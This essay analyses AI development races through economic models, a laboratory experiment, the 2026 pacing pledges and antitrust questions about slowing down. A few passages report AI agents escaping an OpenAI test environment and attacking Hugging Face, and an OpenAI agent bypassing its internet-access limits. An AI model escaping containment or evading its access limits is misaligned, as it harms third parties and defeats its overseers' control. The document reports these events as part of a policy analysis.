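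A fit can also be impossible if safety work is so slow that a 12-month pause would leave the probability of catastrophe above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having a powerful system rather than from making it more powerful. In the extreme case where developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure to the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

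### When one developer slows down, or all of them publish

Suppose one of the three developers cuts its research from 50% of its computing power to the common-rule level of 0.06%. According to Gan, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if all three cut to 0.06%. If the developer instead cuts to 5%, its rivals cut to 44% and the probability falls to 65%, compared with 40% if a common rule held all three to 5%.

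Restraint by one developer looks weak in these results partly because that developer is only a third of the industry. The first cut reduces cumulative hazard by about 41% as much as the common rule does, which is more than a third because the rivals also slow down a little. It achieves a smaller fraction of the common rule's reduction in the probability of catastrophe, because two fast developers are enough to keep that probability high.

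When one of three developers slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business each developer keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's example, the prize is worth exactly three times that business, so the rivals respond only to large changes.

Racing also offsets part of any improvement in safety. If every developer had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%, racing developers would raise their capability research to 75%, using all the computing power they had left. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety. Audits that check safety work but don't limit speed, such as those in the White House Accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, can therefore reduce the danger without ending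 the race.

Open source has a much larger effect in the model, at least in an ideal form in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Developers then share one frontier, so nobody can get ahead and the contest disappears. The hazard externality also disappears. When one of three developers does more research, it moves the shared arrival date and the shared danger by a third as much as if all three had. It therefore weighs the two in the same proportion as the whole industry would, and its hurdle is r. Average research falls to the common-rule level of 0.06%.

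Actual open releases fall short of this. A company that publishes six months late has a six-month lead, which brings back part of the contest. It can also keep its best research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever it publishes. Gan's model also leaves out what criminals could do with published findings, because the catastrophe in it comes from developers losing control of their own systems. The result mainly shows how much of the developers' hurry depends on secrecy.

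### Whether more competitors make the race worse

In Gan's main example, the racing hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that a more crowded field is more dangerous. In their model, firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual work, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

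One of these economists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025). In that model, one developer is safer than two, but two are usually more reckless than three or more. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but a catastrophe follows if the least restricted version crosses a threshold nobody knows in advance.

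A developer that is stricter than its most reckless rival falls behind without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions until they match that rival's. All developers end up equally strict, at a level that depends only on the one that values winning most. Polborn's historical example is the fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought a Nazi victory preferable to any chance of that, but later settled on an acceptable limit of about three in a million.

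The temptation to loosen further depends on the number of developers, N. Let v be the value of winning, as a multiple of what the most eager developer would lose in a catastrophe, and let α measure how strongly the strength of a technology affects who wins. The developers will stay at a given level only if loosening by 1% would cut the chance of survival by at least α(N − 1)v / (N(N + v)) per cent. If v is 0.1 and α is 1, this threshold is 0.024 per cent for two developers, 0.016 for five and 0.009 for ten. Here, the temptation weakens as developers are added, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins. But if v exceeds 1, meaning that the most eager developer values winning more than avoiding the catastrophe, the temptation is stronger with three developers than with two.

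The models' results differ mainly because of how they represent danger. In Gan's main version, each of N developers accounts for 1/N of the industry's danger, so one company that speeds up adds less danger in a field of five than in a field of two. In Polborn's, any developer that goes beyond the others raises the danger for everyone by the full amount, however many developers there are. Adding developers lowers each one's chance of winning without reducing the danger it creates by going further.

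Gan also considers a case where each system's danger is fixed. The hurdle is then 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, so individual developers no longer become steadily more reckless as their number rises. Total risk still rises in his calculations, which cover one to five developers, because each added developer brings another dangerous system. In Polborn's model, an extra developer adds no danger of its own if it stays at the same level as the others.

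The right assumption for AI depends on how systems fail. If developers use similar methods and the same unknown level of capability is dangerous whichever of them reaches it, Polborn's single threshold is reasonable. If each company can lose control of its own model, every additional company adds risk. The break-ins of 2026 involved models from several developers in separate incidents, which supports the second assumption for accidents of that size but is weak evidence about how a catastrophe would start.

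### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a developer may stay in a race even when it expects to lose by taking part. In their model, firms expect to gain from AGI as long as the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they expect AGI to leave them worse off but race anyway.

Suppose somebody is certain to build AGI. The winning firm gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 60 if there is one. With two firms, the probability of catastrophe is 20% and each firm is equally likely to win, so each expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 60 = 28. With five firms, the probability is 40% and each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 60 = −12. If one of the five dropped out and the probability fell to 36%, that firm would expect −21.6, because it could no longer win but could still lose 60. So it stays, although all five would be better off if nobody built AGI.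 These numbers are invented, but UChicago Harris (2026), in an article about the research, gives the same reasoning in words. It suggests that this may be why some company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it.

When firms have more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk also depends on the critical size. In a field below that size, firms may put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the risk, while in a larger field the extra resources increase it.

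In the model in David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a shared loss does not affect the choice between leading and following, however large it is. Suppose deployment has a 60% chance of success. If it succeeds, the leader gains 100 and the follower gains nothing; each loses 200 if it fails. The leader expects 60 − 80 = −20 and the follower expects −80. If each would lose 400 instead, they expect −100 and −160. Leading is better by 60 in both cases.

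Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers deploy at an expected loss. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. If failure causes a loss of 200, deployment has a negative expected value for any prize below about 133. If the loss is 400, that threshold rises to about 267. In both cases, developers who fear coming second would deploy anyway.

He also argues that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, will not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. This follows if the rival is certain to deploy, its system is as dangerous as one's own, and the follower gets almost nothing. Each of these conditions is doubtful. Rivals a few months apart today often share a market, and a disaster could lead governments to restrict all of them at once, as Anthropic warned its investors. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI held back a model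 and Anthropic postponed a training run. These steps are weak evidence against Tan's claim, because the delays were short and the race continued.

Tan acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon has the opposite result, in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. The results differ because in their model, if one developer holds back, its rival may too, and then nobody suffers the catastrophe. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and the rival will go ahead, so holding back only changes who causes the catastrophe. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh also find that high risk can rule out endless racing.

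Gan's developers fall somewhere in between. They expect their rivals to keep going, but each has a dangerous system of its own, so a developer that slows down removes some danger that its rivals would not replace. In his main example, greater danger therefore makes developers more careful, though much less careful than they would be if they decided together.

### A race in the laboratory

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports one of the few tests. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played the role of a company in a race against one other participant.

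In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If only one player chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 units for the round and the other earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each one after it. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

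Unsafe choices also created a risk of losing everything, but only for players who won or tied. A player who had been unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The earlier calculation implies that in the 60% and 90% groups, two players who were always unsafe could expect to earn far less than two who were always safe.

Participants still chose unsafe development more than half the time. From the second round on, the rate was 64% in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted before collecting data that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Participants' taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, also did not predict how they played.

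The 10% group was less careful than the other two, but the difference was only just significant. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers added that group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

The opponent's previous move mattered more. In a simple version of the analysis, a player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development after the opponent made a safe move had about a 70% chance after an unsafe move. In fuller versions, the second figure was about 65% for players whose own previous move had been safe. In the statistical model the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

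The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of unsafe development to about 57%. This effect was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for both effects only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the results.

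The experiment is also weaker evidence about competition than its title suggests. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison group without one. The experiment also does not test the hazard externality, because an unsafe player risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer puts other people at risk.

Unlike a participant playing for £2, a company also has a board, lawyers and months in which to decide, and it would lose far more by failing. Those differences could make it more careful, or less careful if its managers' jobs depend on staying ahead. The habit of matching a rival's last move, which is also common in other repeated games, probably carries over to companies. This habit can encourage safety as well as risk, since participants were more likely to choose safe development after their opponent had done so.

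## When competing developers can hold back together

Each developer in Gan's model treats its rivals' speeds as fixed, but real companies watch one another for years and can respond. If a company slows down, its rival may slow down too, whereas speeding up may start a race that leaves the company worse off.

### A race in which firms react to each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government to make them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (pausing) to top speed (racing). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate below top speed, which raises the safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle. A disaster can strike only while the leading firm's AI is above this threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for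 good. Once the leader has passed the threshold, a pause removes the danger only when the threshold catches up, because the AI that the leader has already built remains dangerous until then.

Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Suppose a firm developing at top speed adds 40 percentage points to its annual profit growth, while its rival doing the same subtracts 20. The threshold rises at half of top speed, and firms discount future profits by 30% a year. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by 20% a year. If both pace, developing only as fast as the threshold rises, each one's profit grows by 10% a year without any danger. If one races while the other paces, the racer's profit grows by 30% a year and the other's stays flat.

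The table gives the value of all future profits as a multiple of current annual profit. It assumes the danger is the same however far AI is above the threshold.

| Danger above the threshold, per year | Both race | Both pace | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 15% | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing only |

When the danger is 5%, each firm can secure a payoff of at least 6.7 by racing, so no promise to pace for a payoff of 5 would hold. At 15%, both firms would rather pace, but they can still get stuck in a race. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down, it could escape the danger for a while by pacing, but that would cut its profit growth by 20 percentage points, so it races too. At 25%, the same firm would gain by pacing, even though its rival will soon catch up and bring the danger back.

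The boundaries between these cases are 10% and 20%. In general, the lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α, where g is the safe speed as a share of top speed, α is the effect of a firm's own development on its profit growth, and β is the effect of its rival's development. The gap between them is (1 − g)β, so firms can get stuck in a race that both dislike only if each one's progress hurts the other.

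Firms can also sustain pacing through a threat, where each paces as long as the other does and both race forever once either departs. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the danger is below the upper boundary, this threat sustains pacing exactly when both firms earn at least as much from pacing as from racing. Once firms can see and answer each other's moves, the prisoner's dilemma turns into something closer to a stag hunt, where mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Under some conditions, both firms would earn more from partial restraint, in which they take turns pushing beyond the threshold, than from pacing.

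Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If the threshold rose at 80% of top speed, the boundaries would fall to 4% and 8%, and firms facing a 5% danger could pace. They would give up less growth by pacing, because they could grow almost as fast as in a race. But if the danger increases steadily with the distance above the threshold, some risk of a race remains even when safety advances at nearly top speed. In that case patience also helps, because the worst dangers come late in a race and impatient firms ignore them.

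Whether firms hold back depends heavily on how far AI is already ahead of safety. On the numbers above, two evenly matched firms facing a 15% danger would wait for safety only if it could catch up within about a year. At 25%, they would wait up to about two years. If safety needed longer, they would keep racing, because a pause would leave them exposed to disaster while their profits did not grow. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. If Lifland is right, companies are much less likely to wait voluntarily.

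### Hidden models and uncounted victims

Firms can respond to a rival's move only if they see it, and AI companies often have better models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a fixed delay before a rival can observe new capabilities. A firm that races unseen for a year, at twice the speed of safety progress, gains a lead equal to half a year's work at top speed, which its rival cannot undo by responding later.

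Pacing can work under more secrecy when the danger is greater. In the example, if the danger is 15%, pacing works even with a delay of about three years before others learn what a company is doing. If the danger is 11%, it works only with a delay of up to about six months. Below 10% it fails even without secrecy, and from 20% upwards it works with a delay of any length. Independent evaluators who work inside companies and report on unreleased models could shorten the delay. Longer testing before release lengthens it unless the company tells others what it is testing.

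This version of the model assumes that AI earns profits and creates danger only after release. The assumption about danger is doubtful, because a model can evidently do harm before any rival or customer has seen it. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

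The firms in the model also count only their own lost profits. At a 5% danger, racing is worth 1.7 years' profit more to each firm than pacing, or 3.3 years of one firm's profit to the two together. If outsiders discounted the future at the firms' rate of 30%, their expected loss from the race would be a seventh of the damage a disaster would do to them. Once that damage exceeded about 23 times one firm's annual profit, outsiders would lose more from the race than the firms gained, and the firms would still race. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms counted social losses. The firms also don't count the benefits of faster progress to customers, so they could pace when society would prefer them to hurry.

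### Five conditions for cooperation

In their 2019 paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then at OpenAI, listed five conditions that favour cooperation. Developers are more likely to hold back together if they trust one another, gain a lot from mutual restraint, lose little by holding back alone, gain little by cheating, and would all suffer if nobody held back. Their examples were self-driving cars and facial recognition, but the conditions are general enough to check against the events of 2026.

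Trust among competing developers has grown from a low level. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how the four biggest laboratories set aside years of feuds and endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Yet Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, interprets their later pleas for regulation as an admission that they don't trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. The gain from mutual restraint is disputed because it depends on whether Amodei or Lifland is right about how much time safety work needs.

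An American company that holds back alone still puts itself at a serious disadvantage, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Chinese competitors may be a smaller problem than they look. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. Chinese laboratories would have less to copy if all American ones slowed down, but this does not help a company that slows down while its American rivals carry on.

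The temptation to cheat has probably increased. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. A company that gets ahead may then pull further ahead. The 2019 paper predicted that very rapid development would widen the gaps between companies, but added that being first may bring no advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

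The growing prospect of shared losses has favoured restraint more than any other change in conditions. Amodei urges every frontier company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, and his company has told investors that anyone's accident could lead to restrictions on everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have more reason to pace themselves when the danger to all of them grows, and more reason to race when the reward for their own progress grows. If that reward rose from 40% to 45% in the model's example, the danger needed to sustain pacing would rise from 10% to 12.5%. Nobody has measured whether the danger or the reward has grown more.

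### Promises that depend on rivals

A threat to race if the other firm races is a conditional commitment, and developers have put similar conditions into their own policies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

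OpenAI set a different condition when it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Both conditions limit what a company loses by being careful alone, which may make it more willing to promise anything. They also weaken the promise when it matters most. A pledge that depends on having a significant lead binds nobody when the leading companies are nearly level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can pace together when they are level. A right to relax safeguards after a rival's careless release ties everyone's standard to the least careful developer, much as in Polborn's model. OpenAI's promise to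 remain more protective would slow the decline in standards.

Anthropic has pledged to slow down if every rival does the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. That scepticism is partly justified, because if each of five rivals had a 90% chance of slowing down, independently of the others, all five would do so only 59% of the time. With eight rivals, the figure is 43%. A pledge that required only most large competitors to join would be more likely to take effect, but it would leave the rest free to race.

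### The pacing episode of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the count later reached 1,386. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

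After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and delayed work on its next model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the training pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compares the August lull to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, but notes that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

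In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and pledged to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported the general direction of the proposals.

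Later that month, an OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. The next day, six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits.

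Developers kept releasing new products. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay that moved the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and better control over the model's behavior. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continued and would make up for part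 of the delay.

Anthropic also began testing a waiting period for new models that advance the frontier. For 14 days after training such a model, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

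OpenAI responded a few hours later by proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. On 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

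### What the companies gave up

| Step | Did it depend on rivals? | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | No | About two weeks of that training |
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators | No | Secrecy and staff time, but little speed |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Revenue from a planned release |
| White House Accord | Six companies signed together | Controls and audits, but no limit on speed |
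| Anthropic delays pretraining | No | At least six weeks, partly offset by smaller experiments |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in capability research | No | Up to two weeks for each frontier model |

Nearly all of these steps were unilateral, which a strict prisoner's dilemma doesn't predict, because in it a developer races whatever its rivals do. The more detailed race models allow for them. A racing developer still slows down if it discovers that its own systems are more dangerous than it thought, and OpenAI had just lost control of its agents twice. Anthropic would lose its lead to anyone who stole its weights, so it had a commercial reason to secure them before it trained another model. A developer without rivals might have made the same decisions about accidents.

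The delay was also a modest sacrifice. Under the contest sensitivity Gan assumes, a six-week delay by one of three equal developers would lower its chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points. Even the sceptical Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its list of risks to investors.

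Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given up more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His account is self-interested, but four months is a long time in this industry, and the delay is better evidence against the simplest race model than the six weeks in November.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the firm that is behind goes at top speed until it catches up. So Google's run of four model releases may be part of pacing, not evidence that rivals exploit restraint. Only what a rival does after drawing level shows whether it is pacing. Google says that the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, so it may already have drawn level or gone ahead in that field. If Google now slowed down, that would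 be much stronger evidence of cooperation than an executive's public support.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that its safety practices spread to other companies, but its progress spurs those companies to go faster. If the industry's best practices are still inadequate, as he believes, spreading them may not be worth the extra speed. Amodei acknowledges the tension and thinks his company's record justifies the approach. Neither can observe how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic.

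### Why an agreement to slow down can look like a cartel

American antitrust law is an obstacle to anything more formal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. For other agreements, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, in which case a safety justification would be unlikely to make it lawful.

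A delay can harm customers while protecting outsiders. Suppose 20 million subscribers would each value a better model at an extra $5 a month, and the developers agree to postpone it for six months. The subscribers lose $600 million. If the delay also reduces by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion, those people's combined expected gain is $1 billion. The agreement is worthwhile overall, but it hurts the customers whom antitrust law protects, and the developers may profit from it because they can sell their old models for longer.

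Courts do not readily accept safety as a reason to compete less. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's defense that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Holland & Knight therefore distinguishes between companies that agree to slow down and companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable. The second arrangement is much safer legally, but the companies still compete with each other.

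On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when they publicly endorsed pacing, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for rules.

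SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and take its dispute to arbitration, but a judge refused to separate it from the other companies, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That decision does not settle whether there was an illegal agreement. American courts generally require more than similar behaviour as proof of one, and the companies kept releasing models after their statements. But plaintiffs can cite as evidence that four competitors endorsed the same restraint within a day.

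In November, four nonprofit groups sued in a San Francisco state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, arguing that the companies endanger the public, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building new*. Such an order would bind all five companies at once and so end their competition to build new models, but it would also deprive the public of any benefits from those models.

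### Whether to allow an exemption

Existing safe harbours protect only some of the cooperation that pacing would need. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects certain joint research ventures. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harms, and ventures that notify the government face lower damages if they lose. Companies could use the act for joint safety research, but it offers little protection for an agreement to train models more slowly. Competitors are also allowed to lobby together for regulation, but that takes longer and may fail.

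Amodei therefore suggests government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. The argument for a waiver is strongest where each developer would slow down if it knew the others would too. A waiver would let them agree on a capability level, the tests a model must pass before anyone goes beyond it, and who inspects the results. When he signed the employees' letter, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms even before the government gets involved. Doing so without legal protection would be risky for them.

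Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could also use those talks to save on research or keep prices up, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a delay served safety or profit. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes a related objection, calling Amodei's proposed legislation regulatory capture because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments more easily than small firms can. Amodei's rules are for frontier models, which partly answers this objection, but a new company would face the costs just as it became a serious competitor.

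Companies need no antitrust exemption to admit outside evaluators, because each can do so without consulting its rivals. If evaluators published enough for each company to see that the others were holding back, they could also make pacing possible without any agreement. But Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning about visible capabilities applies equally to visible prices, and firms that can watch each other closely find it easier to keep prices high. Evaluators would do less harm to competition if they reported on dangerous capabilities and safeguards but kept prices and release plans confidential.

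The type of limit also affects who benefits. If all developers agreed to improve their models at the same rate, today's leaders would stay ahead while the agreement lasted. A cap on capability would let slower companies catch up while the leaders waited. Amodei's fifth legislative principle is closer to a cap. It would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Under such a rule, Anthropic would lose part of its lead if its safeguards were not ready, but it would gain on its rivals if theirs took longer.

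## Why firms that use AI may adopt it too fast or too slowly

Most firms that use AI did not build it, so they have no lead in AI development to protect, but their decisions still affect outsiders. A firm may adopt a system too fast, before anyone knows what harm it does, and if the firm cuts jobs, the workers it lays off may buy less from other firms. Adoption may also be too slow, as when a hospital turns down a tool that would mostly benefit patients, or a firm waits for others to find out how to use one.

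### Adopting before the harm is known

Some harms from a new technology become clear only after years, when it may be too late to stop using it. A school system that has rebuilt its teaching around chatbots may be unable to go back even if it finds that pupils are learning less. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt such a technology.

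In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some of the sectors that had switched could not then switch back, and the damage they do would grow as the technology improved. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where misuse would do the least damage and add the others as a disaster becomes less likely.

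In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot go back. The yearly damage in each of those sectors is one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and society discounts the future at 4% a year.

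After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen falls to 8.4%, and after 40 years it falls to 3.3%. On these numbers, no sector should switch for about 18 years. By year 30, 29% of sectors should have switched, and the last should switch in about year 43.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, adoption should start after about nine years but take almost 60 to finish. Most of the technology's benefit then lies far in the future, so waiting a few years loses little of it. The possible damage also becomes much larger. A permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year costs about $71 in today's money, while one that grows by 3.8% costs $500. This argument for delay holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

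Firms switch too early because they count only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming that a firm counts the square root of the damage, so if the damage is four times output, the firm counts it as only twice output. Such a firm would switch after about 29 years, although the socially optimal wait is 40. In year 30, 92% of sectors would be using the new technology instead of the socially optimal 29%.

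A tax on using the technology can correct this, but a single rate for every sector may not. Suppose AI-made disinformation would do damage worth 5 times the output of social media platforms, of which the platforms would bear only 1.5 times their output. In freight, the damage would be 2 times output, of which the firms would bear 1.8 times. Society would be better off if freight adopted first, but the platforms would adopt first under any uniform tax because they expect to bear a smaller loss. In year 20 of the example, the right tax would be about 53% of output for social media and 3% for freight.

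If regulators cannot set separate rates, they can let low-damage sectors adopt freely and bar the rest until a fixed date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox and show that, in their model, some version of it is always better than leaving firms alone. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans models two competing lines of research and finds that liability for actual harm often works better than restrictions in advance.

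Under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, firms can adopt a technology too fast but never too slowly, because each firm keeps everything the technology produces and bears at most all of the damage. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might reveal which uses are harmful or safe, which would be a reason to try the technology in a few sectors first.

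### Saved wages and lost customers

A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the wages it saves. The workers then spend less, which hurts every firm they buy from. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model an industry of equal firms that sell the same product and each decide how many of their jobs to automate.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and AI could do the job for $15,000, a saving of $35,000. Workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay through new work or benefits, and workers spend half their income on this industry's product. Each lost job costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000 = $17,500 in sales. If there are ten firms, the firm that cut the job loses only $1,750 of those sales.

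The firm must also pay to fit AI into its work, and each additional job is harder to automate. Suppose this cost rises evenly from almost nothing for the easiest job to $50,000 for the hardest. A firm deciding alone counts only its own $1,750 share of the loss, so it stops when the cost reaches $35,000 − $1,750 = $33,250, after automating 66.5% of its jobs. Ten firms deciding together would count the whole $17,500 loss and stop at 35%.

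| Firms in the industry | Jobs automated | Gain in profit per original job | Average income per original worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $3,063 | $37,750 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $2,297 | $31,625 |
| 10 | 66.5% | $582 | $26,725 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $25,500 |

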